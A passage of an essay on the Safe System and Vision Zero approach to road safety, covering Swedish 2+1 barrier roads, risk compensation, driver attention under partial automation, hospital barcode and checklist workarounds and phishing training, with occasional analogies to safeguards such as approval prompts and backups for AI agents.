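The name "Safe System" comes from Australia. When Tingvall moved there in 1998, the head of Victoria's road authority hated Vision Zero, so a colleague or someone on his staff thought of a less provocative name for the same thing. The Netherlands had meanwhile developed a similar policy called Sustainable Safety. According to the European Commission, the maximum speeds in the updated version of Sustainable Safety follow Tingvall and Haworth's.

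The International Transport Forum (ITF) now bases the Safe System approach on four principles. First, people make mistakes that can lead to crashes. Second, the human body can tolerate only limited force. Third, road users must act with care and within the law, but they share responsibility for safety with those who design, build and manage roads and vehicles. Fourth, all parts of the system need strengthening together, so that if one fails, the others still protect people. In *The Safe System framework*, the ITF lists these parts as safe roads, safe speeds, safe vehicles, safe road-user behaviour and care after a crash, with a management system to coordinate them.

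When a driver takes a bend too fast, electronic stability control may keep the car on the road. If it doesn't, a flexible barrier can catch the car before it reaches the trees, the car's body and the seat belt can absorb much of the impact, and an ambulance crew can keep an injury from becoming fatal. Speeding makes each of these layers less effective, which helps explain why speed is listed separately. According to the International Transport Forum's *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016), a road is safe only if the permitted speed does not exceed what all these protections together can absorb.

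Drivers can't disable many of these layers. Someone who ignores the speed limit can't remove the crash barrier or cancel the ambulance. AI safeguards are often easier to disable, because users can turn off approval prompts and operators can cancel backups. The Safe System approach works less well with safeguards that people can choose not to use, as seat belts show.

### What drivers still have to do

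The speeds in Tingvall and Haworth's table are safe only if everyone wears a seat belt. Tingvall adds that the original model also assumed a well-built car and a sober driver who keeps to the limit. By his account, fewer than 30 per cent of the car occupants who died in Sweden at that time had been wearing a belt, so many of the deaths fell outside the model. Belt use among all occupants would have been higher, because people without belts are more likely to die.

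Official statements of the approach have kept this condition. The International Transport Forum (ITF) says that "road users respecting the road rules" have the right to expect safety. Aarts (2022), in a *Road Safety Thematic Report* for the European Commission, expects road users "to normally obey the rules" but leaves ultimate responsibility with the designers. Transport ministers were stricter in the ITF's *Policy Recommendation on Comprehensive Road Safety Policy* (2025), which makes compliance with laws on speed, seat belts and helmets a requirement for reducing deaths. A Safe System can keep people safe despite many violations, but not every kind. Tingvall and Haworth concede that a road safe for people without seat belts may be unrealistic.

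One proposal for drivers who won't comply is to build the rule into the car. A seat belt interlock keeps the car from being driven until the belt is fastened. An alcohol interlock requires the driver to breathe into a device before the engine will start, and an intelligent speed limiter holds the car to the local limit. Strictly speaking, these devices aren't forgiving design, as a barrier is, because they make the violation itself hard to commit. The Safe System approach therefore tolerates violations that the road and the car can absorb, and uses technology to prevent those that would defeat the other protections.

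Tingvall and Haworth expected seat belt interlocks to do little about unbelted driving for the first five years, and wanted other methods used in the meantime. They hoped that companies buying fleets of cars would create demand for the interlocks.

Milder devices may be enough for most people. In 2006 Krafft and colleagues published observations of about 3,000 Swedish drivers. Belt use was 82.3 per cent in cars without a belt reminder, 93.0 per cent in cars with a mild reminder and 98.9 per cent in cars with a more insistent one. Buyers of cars with reminders may have been more careful to begin with, so the devices probably don't explain the whole difference. Still, a warning sound would have had little effect if most unbelted drivers had been determined to refuse. On these figures, it seems that only about one driver in a hundred would need an interlock.

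By 2017, 97 per cent of Sweden's public-transport buses had alcohol interlocks, according to the bus companies' association. Tingvall considers the breath test they use today impractical for private cars, because every driver would have to take it at every start. If one trip in 500 involved a drunk driver, 499 sober people would be tested for each drunk one caught. He would prefer a system that sober drivers never notice and nobody can tamper with, perhaps one that reacts to driving that looks drunk instead of measuring alcohol. A bus company can make the test a condition of the job, just as an employer can set the permissions of the agents its staff use, but only the state has that kind of authority over private motorists.

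### Objections about cost and freedom

Tingvall considers the economists' criticism the most serious. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that eliminating one cause of death could cost so much that too little money would be left to fight the others, and total deaths might rise. Sweden's transport research institute objected that Vision Zero would use society's resources badly. If the money for rebuilding one last dangerous junction would save one life on the road or ten in hospitals, spending it on the junction means nine more people die.

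One of Tingvall's replies is that human life should not be weighed against efficient transport. Just as an employer may not trade workers' lives for profit, a road authority should not trade road users' lives for shorter journeys. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to weigh deaths against travel time, but it doesn't answer Elvik, who is weighing deaths against other deaths.

His other reply is that saving lives became cheaper. He says that saving one life a year took an investment of three billion kronor in 1995 and 300 million five years later. This does answer Elvik's objection, which is strongest if each further life costs more to save than the one before. But he is one of the policy's founders and says himself that his account isn't objective. His figures also describe the early years, when cheap improvements were still available, and the last few deaths could be far more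 expensive to prevent. Aarts cites an evaluation of the Dutch programme that put its benefits at roughly two to four times its costs, but this also shows only that the early measures were good value, not that preventing every death would be.

Elvik's estimate also has a weakness. He calculated how many deaths a given expense would cause from the fact that richer populations live longer, but that link is too poorly understood to support the calculation. The simpler point that the same money could save more lives elsewhere still holds without that estimate.

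No country gives safety absolute priority, since that would mean stopping most traffic. The International Transport Forum acknowledged in 2016 that even the pioneering countries still have to consider mobility and efficiency, and the ministers' 2025 recommendation calls cost-benefit analysis useful for choosing between measures. The principle that remains is weaker but easier to defend than a promise to put safety above everything else: a road authority should treat each compromise as temporary and keep looking for a way to end it.

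Other critics object on grounds of freedom. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and transport safety policy*, compares driving with skiing and swimming, which kill people every year but prompt few calls for regulation because participants accept the risk. The comparison is weak for most traffic victims, who were trying to get to work or school, often had no safer way to travel, and in many cases died because of someone else's driving.

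Her 2015 argument about interlocks is harder to dismiss. A law against drunk driving leaves the driver free to break it and face the penalty, while an interlock takes that choice away. Defenders reply that stopping a drunk driver isn't paternalism because he endangers other people. That reply works for alcohol and speed, but it is much less convincing for seat belts, which mainly protect the wearer. Tingvall answers that many of a car's other protections work far less well without the belt, but the person who refused to wear it is still mostly the one at risk. A belt interlock is paternalistic, and its supporters need to argue that preventing a death is worth a small restriction on the driver.

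Vision Zero can also become unfair when governments adopt the name without its division of responsibility. Aarts notes that some use it mainly to raise public awareness or urge road users to behave better. In 2017, three years after New York adopted Vision Zero, its police confiscated more than 900 electric bikes from delivery workers, most of them immigrants, according to a 2018 study by Lee, who argues that the bikes had caused few injuries. Under Tingvall and Haworth's third rule, the city would have had to ask why the couriers were breaking the law and whether changing the streets or the bikes could keep everyone safe.

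## Have forgiving roads saved lives, or made drivers careless?

In the 1990s Sweden had about 3,700 kilometres of wide main road, most of it 13 metres across, with one traffic lane and a broad hard shoulder in each direction. Almost 100 people died and 400 were severely injured on these roads every year, according to Carlsson (2009), in *Evaluation of 2+1-roads with cable barriers*. Typically a driver left the lane and hit a tree or an oncoming car. Few of the head-on crashes involved deliberate risk-taking. Only 10 to 15 per cent happened during overtaking, according to Löfqvist (2019), in *Road safety measures on Swedish roads*, so a stricter ban on overtaking would not have prevented most of them.

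From 1998 the road administration began converting these roads into "2+1" roads, which fit three lanes into the same 13 metres. The middle lane switches direction every kilometre or two, so drivers going each way get a chance to overtake. A steel cable barrier separates the two directions, so a driver who drifts left hits the cable instead of oncoming traffic.

### What the cable barrier changed

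The early evidence comes from 25 converted roads, 380 kilometres in all, which were fast and closed to pedestrians and slow vehicles. In *2+1 Roads with Cable Barriers*, Berdica, Bergh and Carlsson compared the roads' record up to July 2003 with the road administration's prediction for the same traffic on the old design. The prediction was 28 deaths, but two people died. Neither was in a car, and one was cycling the wrong way in the dark. There were 54 deaths and serious injuries in total against a predicted 111, a fall of 51 per cent. Because the numbers are small, the true fall could be between 33 and 69 per cent.

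On the nine roads with complete records, the crash rate was about 45 per cent higher than on similar roads without a barrier, mainly because cars kept hitting the cable. One 32-kilometre stretch north of Gävle had 300 cable strikes in about five years. Tingvall had noticed the same pattern of more crashes but less harm at roundabouts. But some of the strikes did not prevent a serious crash. The new lanes left less room for error, and on the old road some of those drivers would have drifted over the line and back without meeting anyone.

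The barrier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the builders also cleared trees, smoothed slopes and laid new surfaces. Berdica and colleagues therefore also compared the 2+1 roads with roads that had the best roadsides but no barrier. The rate of death and serious injury was still 40 per cent lower on the 2+1 roads.

Later results were at least as good. Vadeby reports in *Results*, a presentation of the Swedish evaluations, that deaths fell by 77 per cent, while the number of injury crashes hardly changed. The barrier reduced harm less where the speed limit was higher. Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 63 per cent where the limit was 90 km/h and by 51 per cent where it was 110.

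Regression to the mean can make any road improvement look better than it is. Authorities tend to rebuild a road after a few bad years, and a road that has had bad luck will usually improve even if left alone. This matters less for the first 2+1 roads, because the evaluators compared them with the norm for their type rather than with their own worst years. Vadeby and Björketun (2016), in *Säker framkomlighet*, checked directly for regression to the mean on a narrower version of the design. They followed 15 roads, totalling about 105 kilometres, that the administration had converted from two-lane roads roughly nine metres wide.

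Before the conversion, 70 people died or were badly hurt between junctions over 1,871 million kilometres of traffic. Afterwards, 8 were, over 1,054 million kilometres. (The unit is strictly the axle-pair kilometre, in which a car counts once and a long lorry up to four times.) That is a fall of 80 per cent in the rate. But over the same years the figure for state-owned rural roads in general had dropped to 0.71 of its earlier level, so the conversion can take credit only for the rest:

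(8 ÷ 1,054) ÷ (70 ÷ 1,871) ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.29

The corrected fall is therefore 71 per cent, and a further correction for regression to the mean left it at 71 per cent. The roads became safer even though the administration had meanwhile raised the speed limit from 90 to 100 km/h on 14 of the 15.

The result is weaker when junctions, where the barrier has to stop, are included, and it depends on a single crash. That junction crash seriously injured six people and involved a driver whom police suspected of drinking. The overall fall is 62 per cent without the crash and 44 per cent with it. Vadeby and Björketun feature the higher figure in their summary because one extreme event shouldn't dominate a small sample. That is statistically reasonable, but a design meant to protect people from drunk drivers ought to be judged partly on crashes involving them, so 44 per cent seems the fairer figure here.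 Both figures are uncertain because the follow-up was short and Swedish police recorded injuries poorly in 2014.

Conversion is cheap by the standards of road building. Löfqvist gives a typical cost of £300,000 to £500,000 per kilometre and attributes some 50 fewer deaths a year to about 2,900 kilometres of 2+1 road. On those figures, the programme cost around £1.2 billion to build, or roughly £800,000 per death prevented if the roads last 30 years, without counting the serious injuries prevented. Löfqvist puts the extra maintenance at £1,500 per kilometre a year, which would add less than £100,000 per death prevented, though repairs cost several times as much in the early years.

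These roads have drawbacks besides the expense. Repair crews work beside fast traffic, and on one converted road two thirds of breakdowns and crashes in the single-lane stretches caused a blockage or a queue. Motorcyclists feared the cables, but Löfqvist reports that riders' risk of death or serious injury fell by 40 to 50 per cent.

### Warning the driver or stopping the car

Rumble strips are a cheaper remedy for the same crashes. They are shallow grooves in the road that shake the car and make a loud noise when a wheel crosses them. A strip along the centre line alerts a drifting driver, but if the driver doesn't steer back, the car continues into the other lane.

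Vadeby and Anund (2017), in *Effectiveness and acceptability of milled rumble strips on rural two-lane roads*, studied 1,850 kilometres of Swedish road fitted with the strips. Deaths and serious injuries fell by 20 per cent, give or take 13 percentage points, but the number of injury crashes stayed about the same. With another year of data, Vadeby and Björketun estimated the fall at 15 per cent.

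Those figures depend heavily on the correction for regression to the mean, which in this case increased the estimated benefit instead of reducing it. Roads with bad records had often received speed cameras too, and the researchers left those roads out. The remaining roads had mostly been lucky before the strips were installed, so a plain before-and-after comparison would hide an improvement. Without the correction, Vadeby and Björketun found a fall of just 0.7 per cent. Almost the entire overall effect therefore depends on an estimate of how lucky the roads had been, made with a method from the 1980s that they say may need updating. The evidence is stronger for single-vehicle crashes, which fell by 18 per cent even without the correction, though that could still have been due to chance.

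Some Swedish roads use a third design, which has the 2+1 layout but only paint, or paint and rumble strips, between the two directions. *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*, a case study by the road-safety charity iRAP, reproduces Carlsson's results for these roads alongside those for roads with barriers.

| Measure | Can it stop a drifting car? | Fall in deaths and serious injuries between junctions |
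|---|---|---|
| Rumble strip on a two-lane road | No | 15% |
| 2+1 layout with paint, 90 km/h | No | 39% |
| 2+1 layout with barrier, ordinary road, 90 km/h | Yes | 74% |
| Narrow 2+1 layout with barrier | Yes | 71% |

The roads in the table differ in width, traffic and roadside, so comparisons between rows are only rough. The roads in the two middle rows are the most alike, with the same lane layout and speed limit, and those with the barrier had almost twice the reduction.

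Vadeby and Anund cite simulator research in which hitting a rumble strip brought sleepy drivers back into their lane, but they were as sleepy as before within three or four minutes. As a warning, an approval prompt has the same weakness, because it can interrupt tired users without making them less tired. Still, rumble strips can go where a barrier won't fit or where traffic is too light to justify one, and Sweden had milled about 5,000 kilometres of them by 2015.

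Roundabouts, like barriers, limit harm even when the driver does nothing to avoid it. In the best-known American evaluation, published in 2001, Richard Retting and colleagues studied 24 junctions where roundabouts had replaced stop signs or traffic lights. After correcting for regression to the mean, they found 38 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds, 76 per cent fewer injury crashes and around 90 per cent fewer crashes that killed or disabled someone.

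Cyclists did not benefit everywhere. A 2008 study of 91 roundabouts in Flanders by Stijn Daniels and colleagues found that injury crashes involving cyclists had risen by 27 per cent. A collision at 30 km/h that is gentle for someone in a car can be very serious for a cyclist. Designers of forgiving systems have to decide whose mistakes to forgive and consider who might get hurt by them.

### Results for whole countries and cities

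Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997, the year its parliament adopted Vision Zero. Trafikanalys' official statistics, *Vägtrafikskador 2025*, record 203 deaths in 2025, a fall of 62 per cent. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* reports that Sweden also had the lowest rate in the European Union, at 20 deaths per million people.

Much of the network had changed in the meantime. According to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Analysis of road safety trends 2022*, 86 per cent of traffic on national roads with limits of 90 km/h or more travelled on roads with a median barrier. Including roads with a limit of 80 km/h lowers the share to 65 per cent, partly because of a decision to reduce speed limits on roads without a barrier. Vadeby credits the cut from 90 to 80 km/h on rural roads with 14 fewer deaths a year.

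Even so, the 2+1 roads explain only a modest part of the fall in Sweden's road deaths. Sweden has about 340 fewer road deaths a year than in 1997, and Löfqvist estimates that the 2+1 roads account for 50 of that reduction, or roughly one in seven. Cars became much safer over the same period, and deaths also fell in many countries that never adopted Vision Zero. Trafikverket attributes the long decline in car-occupant deaths to safer cars as well as better roads.

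A comparison within one Swedish region comes closer to separating the effect of road changes from that of newer cars, because drivers on all its roads had access to the same new cars. *Incidence of seriously injured road users in a Swedish region, 2003–2014* found that serious injuries among car occupants fell by 26.5 per cent on rural national roads and rose by 55 per cent on rural regional roads. The study also reported that 88 per cent of the length of the national roads had received barriers, speed cameras or new speed limits by the end of the period. Most of the investment had gone to those roads, so we would expect this pattern if the changes worked, although a shift in traffic could have contributed.

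The study also found that the total number of serious injuries among road users increased, most of all in towns, where the region had done less. Trafikverket likewise reports more serious injuries among cyclists nationally, and barriers between lanes don't protect cyclists who fall.

Norway has pursued the same goal since 2001, according to Lokmat Times, but its road deaths rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025, as MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026) reported. This 28 per cent rise is unusual but well within what chance can produce, so it is not strong evidence that the policy is failing. With totals this small, two years with the same underlying risk would typically differ by about 14 deaths, compared with the 24 here.

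The same caution applies to good news. Helsinki announced that it had no traffic deaths in the twelve months to July 2025. In a city that averages three deaths a year, chance alone would produce a year without any about one time in 20 (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The long-term fall from around 30 deaths a year in the late 1980s is more persuasive. Since then, Helsinki has lowered the speed limit to 30 km/h on more than half of its streets, narrowed many of them and added cameras. Its good public transport also keeps some of the riskiest drivers out of cars. Nobody has worked out how much each of these factors contributed.

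Lower speed limits achieve less when the street stays the same. Belfast introduced a limit of 20 miles an hour (32 km/h) in its city centre in 2016, using signs rather than humps or narrower lanes. *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention* recorded 88 collisions in the year before and 15 per cent fewer three years after. That difference could easily be chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Tingvall and Haworth had asked for streets that generate low speeds, but Belfast's signs relied on drivers choosing to slow down.

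Several American cities adopted the name Vision Zero and saw deaths go up. Los Angeles, which aimed for zero traffic deaths by 2025, had fewer than 200 in 2015 and more than 300 in 2023. San Francisco had 31 in 2014, when it adopted the policy, and around 40 in 2024. Part of the increase was national. American road deaths rose by about 15 per cent between 2015 and 2023, and heavier vehicles and faster driving during the pandemic are among the likely reasons. But deaths rose much faster in Los Angeles than in the country as a whole.

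Los Angeles also rebuilt few of its streets. When it removed traffic lanes in the Playa del Rey district in 2017 to slow cars, commuters protested and the city put the lanes back within months. Los Angeles arguably never really tested the policy it had adopted. Hoboken, a New Jersey city of about 60,000 people, made many small changes to its streets, such as keeping parked cars away from corners so that drivers and pedestrians could see each other. It then went more than seven years without a traffic death. Hoboken is small and dense and would have had few deaths anyway, so the contrast doesn't prove that its street changes made the difference.

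### Do protected drivers take more risks?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that gains from safety equipment tend to disappear. He reasoned that drivers who expect to survive a crash have less reason to avoid one, so they offset some of the extra safety by driving faster or paying less attention. Researchers now call this risk compensation. Peltzman used data from before the United States required seat belts and other equipment in new cars to project how many people would have died without the rules. About as many people died as he had projected. There were signs that drivers had become safer at the expense of pedestrians.

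That argument depends entirely on the projection, because nobody can observe what would have happened in America without car regulation. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that the result depended on the mathematical form Peltzman had chosen. Other plausible forms implied that the rules had saved thousands of lives.

The Swedish barriers provide a cleaner test. Drivers can easily see a steel cable beside their lane, and if they had taken enough extra risk to cancel out its protection, deaths would not have fallen. Vadeby found that average speeds rose by about 2 km/h on roads with a limit of 90. A rule of thumb from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson is that deaths change with roughly the fourth power of average speed, so going from 90 to 92 km/h would raise them by about 9 per cent. The measured fall of 77 per cent already accounts for the effect of higher speeds.

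Drivers also did not seem to grow careless as they got used to the barrier. On the stretch north of Gävle, the rate of cable strikes after October 1999 was 35 per cent lower than in the first 15 months, though the administration widened part of the road in the meantime, which may explain some of the improvement. Drivers interviewed about rumble strips said they overtook less and kept further from the centre line, which is the opposite of risk compensation. However, only four drivers were interviewed, and people tend to describe their own driving favourably.

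The best evidence for Peltzman's side comes from taxis in Munich. In the 1980s Manfred Biehl, Karl Martin Aschenbrenner and colleagues followed a fleet of taxis that were the same except that some had anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can brake hard and still steer. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than those without. Observers rode along as ordinary passengers, without knowing which cars had the brakes. They noted sharper cornering and poorer lane-keeping in the cars that did, which suggests that the drivers responded to the better brakes by driving harder.

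Seat belts produced less of this carelessness. In a 2003 study of belt use and road deaths across the United States, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had claimed. They found no significant sign that people wearing belts drove more dangerously. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin found that after Britain required belts in front seats in 1983, deaths fell sharply among people in those seats but rose somewhat among pedestrians, cyclists and rear-seat passengers. If careless driving caused that increase, it harmed people who weren't wearing belts. But deaths in these smaller groups vary a good deal from year to year, so the cause is hard to establish.

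James Hedlund, an American road-safety researcher, reviewed the arguments in 2000 and concluded that people compensate for a protection only if they notice it, feel that it affects them, have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and are free to change it. Anti-lock brakes met all four conditions for a Munich taxi driver, who could feel them working and earned more by arriving sooner. The cable barrier is just as noticeable, but drivers gain nothing by driving closer to it, and hitting it wrecks the car. Many drivers never notice electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to correct a skid. American researchers credit it with preventing about half of fatal single-vehicle crashes.

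Hedlund's conditions carry over fairly well to an office that uses AI agents. An undo button is visible and lets staff work faster, so some of them will probably check less. Backups that only the hosting company can reach, like the ones that saved PocketOS, don't tempt them to do so. The drawback of hidden protection is that the people it protects won't notice if it stops working.

### Drivers who supervise a car

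Partial automation systems steer within the lane and keep a distance from the car ahead, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The danger is more that drivers have too little to do than that they choose to take risks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has studied what happens to drivers' attention when they use these systems.

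In a 2020 IIHS study with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 20 volunteers drove cars with varying degrees of automation for a month. At first, drivers whose cars could steer themselves behaved much as they did when driving manually. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start. Once they were used to the automated steering, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. A short trial would have missed the change, much as weeks of trouble-free testing misled Summer Yue about her email agent.

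Reminders helped only to a degree. In a study IIHS published in 2024, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles using Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded quickly, and the warnings seldom escalated. But over time the warnings became routine, and the drivers spent more of the intervals between them doing other things. Fourteen volunteers are too few to show how common this is among drivers in general, though it resembles how many developers treat approval prompts.

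Inattention would matter less if the automation prevented enough crashes to make up for it. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked for such a benefit in crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars. Automatic emergency braking and similar features were associated with fewer crashes, but they found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation reduced crashes further. Unlike emergency braking, which acts when the driver has failed to, partial automation gives the driver a dull job and depends on the driver doing it well.

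In March 2024 IIHS began rating how well partial driving automation systems keep drivers involved, and 11 of the first 14 it tested received the lowest grade. The institute wants cars to monitor both the driver's eyes and hands and to escalate their warnings within seconds. It also expects some drivers to ignore every warning, and in those cases it wants the car to slow down, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the trip.

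## What have hospitals and offices learned from staff who work around safeguards?

Nurses giving out medicines in modern hospitals often use a computer that warns them of mistakes. They can usually overrule the warnings, and the computer logs each time they do. Hospitals can therefore study how often people work around a safeguard and whether the safeguard still helps, which operators of AI agents have barely begun to measure.

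### Four ways to tolerate an error

Three people contributed most to the ideas behind such systems. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied control rooms, regarded many errors as failed experiments. People learn a job partly by trying things, and a trial goes badly when they can't see its effects or can't undo them. Donald Norman, an American psychologist, applied similar thinking to software and household objects in the 1980s. Reason, besides classifying errors and violations, explained how managers and designers create the conditions for staff errors long before they happen.

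The strongest technique is to make the wrong action impossible. A microwave oven cuts its power when someone opens the door, so nobody has to remember to switch it off first. Norman calls this a forcing function. Forcing functions suit only actions that are nearly always wrong, as American regulators learned from the seat belt interlocks in cars of the 1974 model year. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could trigger the interlock. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement in October 1974.

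Designers can also make errors visible, as a word processor does by underlining a misspelt word. The writer can ignore the line, which is right for an unusual surname but wrong for a typing slip. This requires little effort from the user, but it helps only if the user looks at the marked errors.

A third technique is to make actions reversible. For example, a deleted file goes to the computer's recycle bin, where its owner can recover it. Norman thought a question such as "Are you sure?" was a poor substitute, because people answer it while they still believe they have picked the right file. They confirm that they want to delete something without checking what it is, and people can answer an approval prompt in the same way.

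Finally, a designer can leave people time to recover from a mistake. A bath's overflow drain gives someone who has forgotten the tap a chance to come back before the floor floods. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way. The extra time only helps if someone notices the problem, so designers usually need to make errors visible too.

Nurses can't take back a medicine once a patient has swallowed it, so hospitals put most of their effort into catching errors before the patient takes the dose.

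### Barcode checks on medicines

In a hospital with barcode checks, the nurse collects the medicines and compares their labels with the patient's electronic record. She scans the barcodes on each medicine and on the patient's wristband. If either doesn't match the prescription, the computer alerts her. She can then fetch the right medicine, or override the alert and enter a reason. She can also override the check when a barcode won't scan.

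For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses skipped a step, such as scanning the wristband. Others did steps in the wrong order, such as recording a dose before the patient had swallowed it, or changed how a step worked, such as muting an alarm that might disturb patients.

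Nurses overrode the check for 10.3 per cent of the medicines they recorded and overrode 4.2 per cent of the checks on patients' identity. The true bypass rate was probably higher, because some workarounds looked normal in the log, which might show a successful scan that had not checked the patient in the bed.

Most of the reasons nurses entered concerned equipment. They attributed 77 per cent of the 31,772 medicine overrides to a barcode that would not scan, without saying why it failed, and another 16 per cent to a barcode that was missing or unreadable. Of the identity-check overrides, 60 per cent involved a missing or unreadable wristband barcode and 22 per cent involved a dead battery or other equipment failure. Nurses wrote that scanning was unnecessary in only three medicine overrides.

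The researchers saw many of these faults themselves, which matters because the explanations came from nurses, and "would not scan" is a convenient reason to enter in a hurry. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands. On some packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms and stayed in the corridor, so nurses in the room could not see the alarm. Scanners gave similar beeps for right and wrong scans.

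Koppel and colleagues linked the 15 workarounds to 31 causes and found none that was malicious. They doubted that repeating the rules or adding more would help much, and argued that "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". The overrides pointed to particular faults that could be fixed to make policy easier to follow. One hospital group, for example, replaced the batteries in all its machines.

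*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), by Poon and colleagues, gives good reason to think the barcode system was worth having despite so many overrides. Observers at an academic medical centre watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the system. Excluding errors in timing, errors occurred in 11.5 per cent of doses without the system and 6.8 per cent with it, a fall of 41 per cent. Errors with the potential to harm the patient fell by about half, from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent.

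The system did even better with transcription errors, which staff make when they copy a doctor's order into the medication record. These fell from 6.1 per cent of orders to none, presumably because the computer passed the orders on and nobody had to copy them. This protection didn't depend on nurses heeding a warning, which they can override.

A rough calculation suggests that the overrides reduced the benefit of scanning only slightly. If nurses at the medical centre skipped the scan for 10.3 per cent of doses, as in the earlier study, and the whole benefit came from the other 89.7 per cent, full compliance would have cut errors by about 46 per cent instead of 41 per cent (41.4 ÷ 0.897). Most of the remaining errors would be ones that scanning misses even when nurses do it. The overrides could matter more if nurses skip the scan mainly in emergencies, when mistakes are more likely, or if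 many workarounds leave no trace. Even so, a manager might prevent more errors by finding out what the scans miss than by trying to eliminate the skipped scans.

Neither study proves what barcodes achieve in every hospital. Poon and colleagues did not assign the system at random, so other changes at the hospital may have helped reduce errors. In *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, a study of six wards in a Dutch university hospital, the share of doses with an error fell less than in Poon and colleagues' study, from 19.5 to 15.8 per cent, even though the hospital introduced automated dispensing at the same time. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes an observational study that found barcode problems still widespread 13 years after Koppel and colleagues catalogued them.

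### Surgical checklists on paper and in practice

A checklist has no alarm, so it depends even more on the people who use it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and checking that the nurses have counted the sponges. The pauses are meant to help the team catch an omission while they can still correct it.

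*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported large reductions in complications and deaths after a checklist was introduced in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, which allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues to look for the same gains across almost the whole province in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014).

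| | Eight hospitals, 2007–08 | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures studied | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Measure of use after introduction | All six steps that researchers tracked: 56.7% of patients | Checklist used, as hospitals reported it: 98% or more after June 2010 |

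Ontario's result is weaker evidence against checklists than it first appears. The fall in deaths could have been chance, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of dying to a 3 per cent increase. That range rules out a halving of deaths but still allows for a modest benefit. The range for complications is narrower, from a 10 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, which leaves less room for a benefit.

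The earlier result may also have overstated the improvement. It compared each hospital with its own past, and the surgical teams knew about the project. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, even though staff took all six tracked steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after. Better compliance with those steps can't explain that drop, but the new team briefings or the extra attention might.

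At another of the eight hospitals, the likely explanation is much clearer. After the checklist was introduced, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Even then, no patient in the study there received all six steps. The partly used checklist probably prevented many infections because staff did give antibiotics on time.

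Ontario's hospitals reported using their checklists 98 per cent of the time. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard, doubted that figure in an editorial published alongside the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Hospital staff, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether a checklist counted as complete, and they had every reason to be generous because the ministry published the results. Even if the figure is accurate, patients could learn very little from it, since a team can go through a checklist without doing everything on it. The 98 per cent in Ontario therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the 56.7 per cent in the earlier study.

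Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where checklists were mandatory but staff fully completed only 39 per cent of them. The odds of death fell by 77 per cent for patients with a complete checklist and did not fall for the others. A fall that large is hard to believe, which weakens the case for enforcement. Teams probably have least time for paperwork when a patient is dying, so an incomplete checklist is partly a sign that the patient was already in grave danger.

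Poor use is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for Ontario's disappointing result. Lack of preparation is less convincing, since 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special programme or training when they introduced the checklist. In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported a better test, a trial in two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The checklist can evidently work, but officials can't tell from compliance figures alone whether it is working.

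### Can an employer teach people to be careful?

Training is an obvious remedy for staff mistakes, and phishing is a good test of whether it works. Phishing emails impersonate a colleague or a trusted company to get the reader to open a harmful link or reveal a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to their own staff and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing exercises at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian health system. The organisation had randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups. Four groups received different kinds of training when they clicked a link in a simulated phishing email: a page of general tips, an interactive lesson, or a version of either that used the email they had just fallen for. The fifth group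 saw only an error message. The ten emails in the trial fooled between 1.8 and 30.8 per cent of recipients, so without an untrained group for comparison, an employer can easily credit its training for a low click rate when the email was just an obvious fake.

Training reduced clicks only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8 per cent of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. If an attacker sent an email of average quality to ten employees who decided independently, the chance that at least one of them clicked would be 77 per cent without training (1 − 0.862¹⁰) and 72 per cent with it (1 − 0.88¹⁰).

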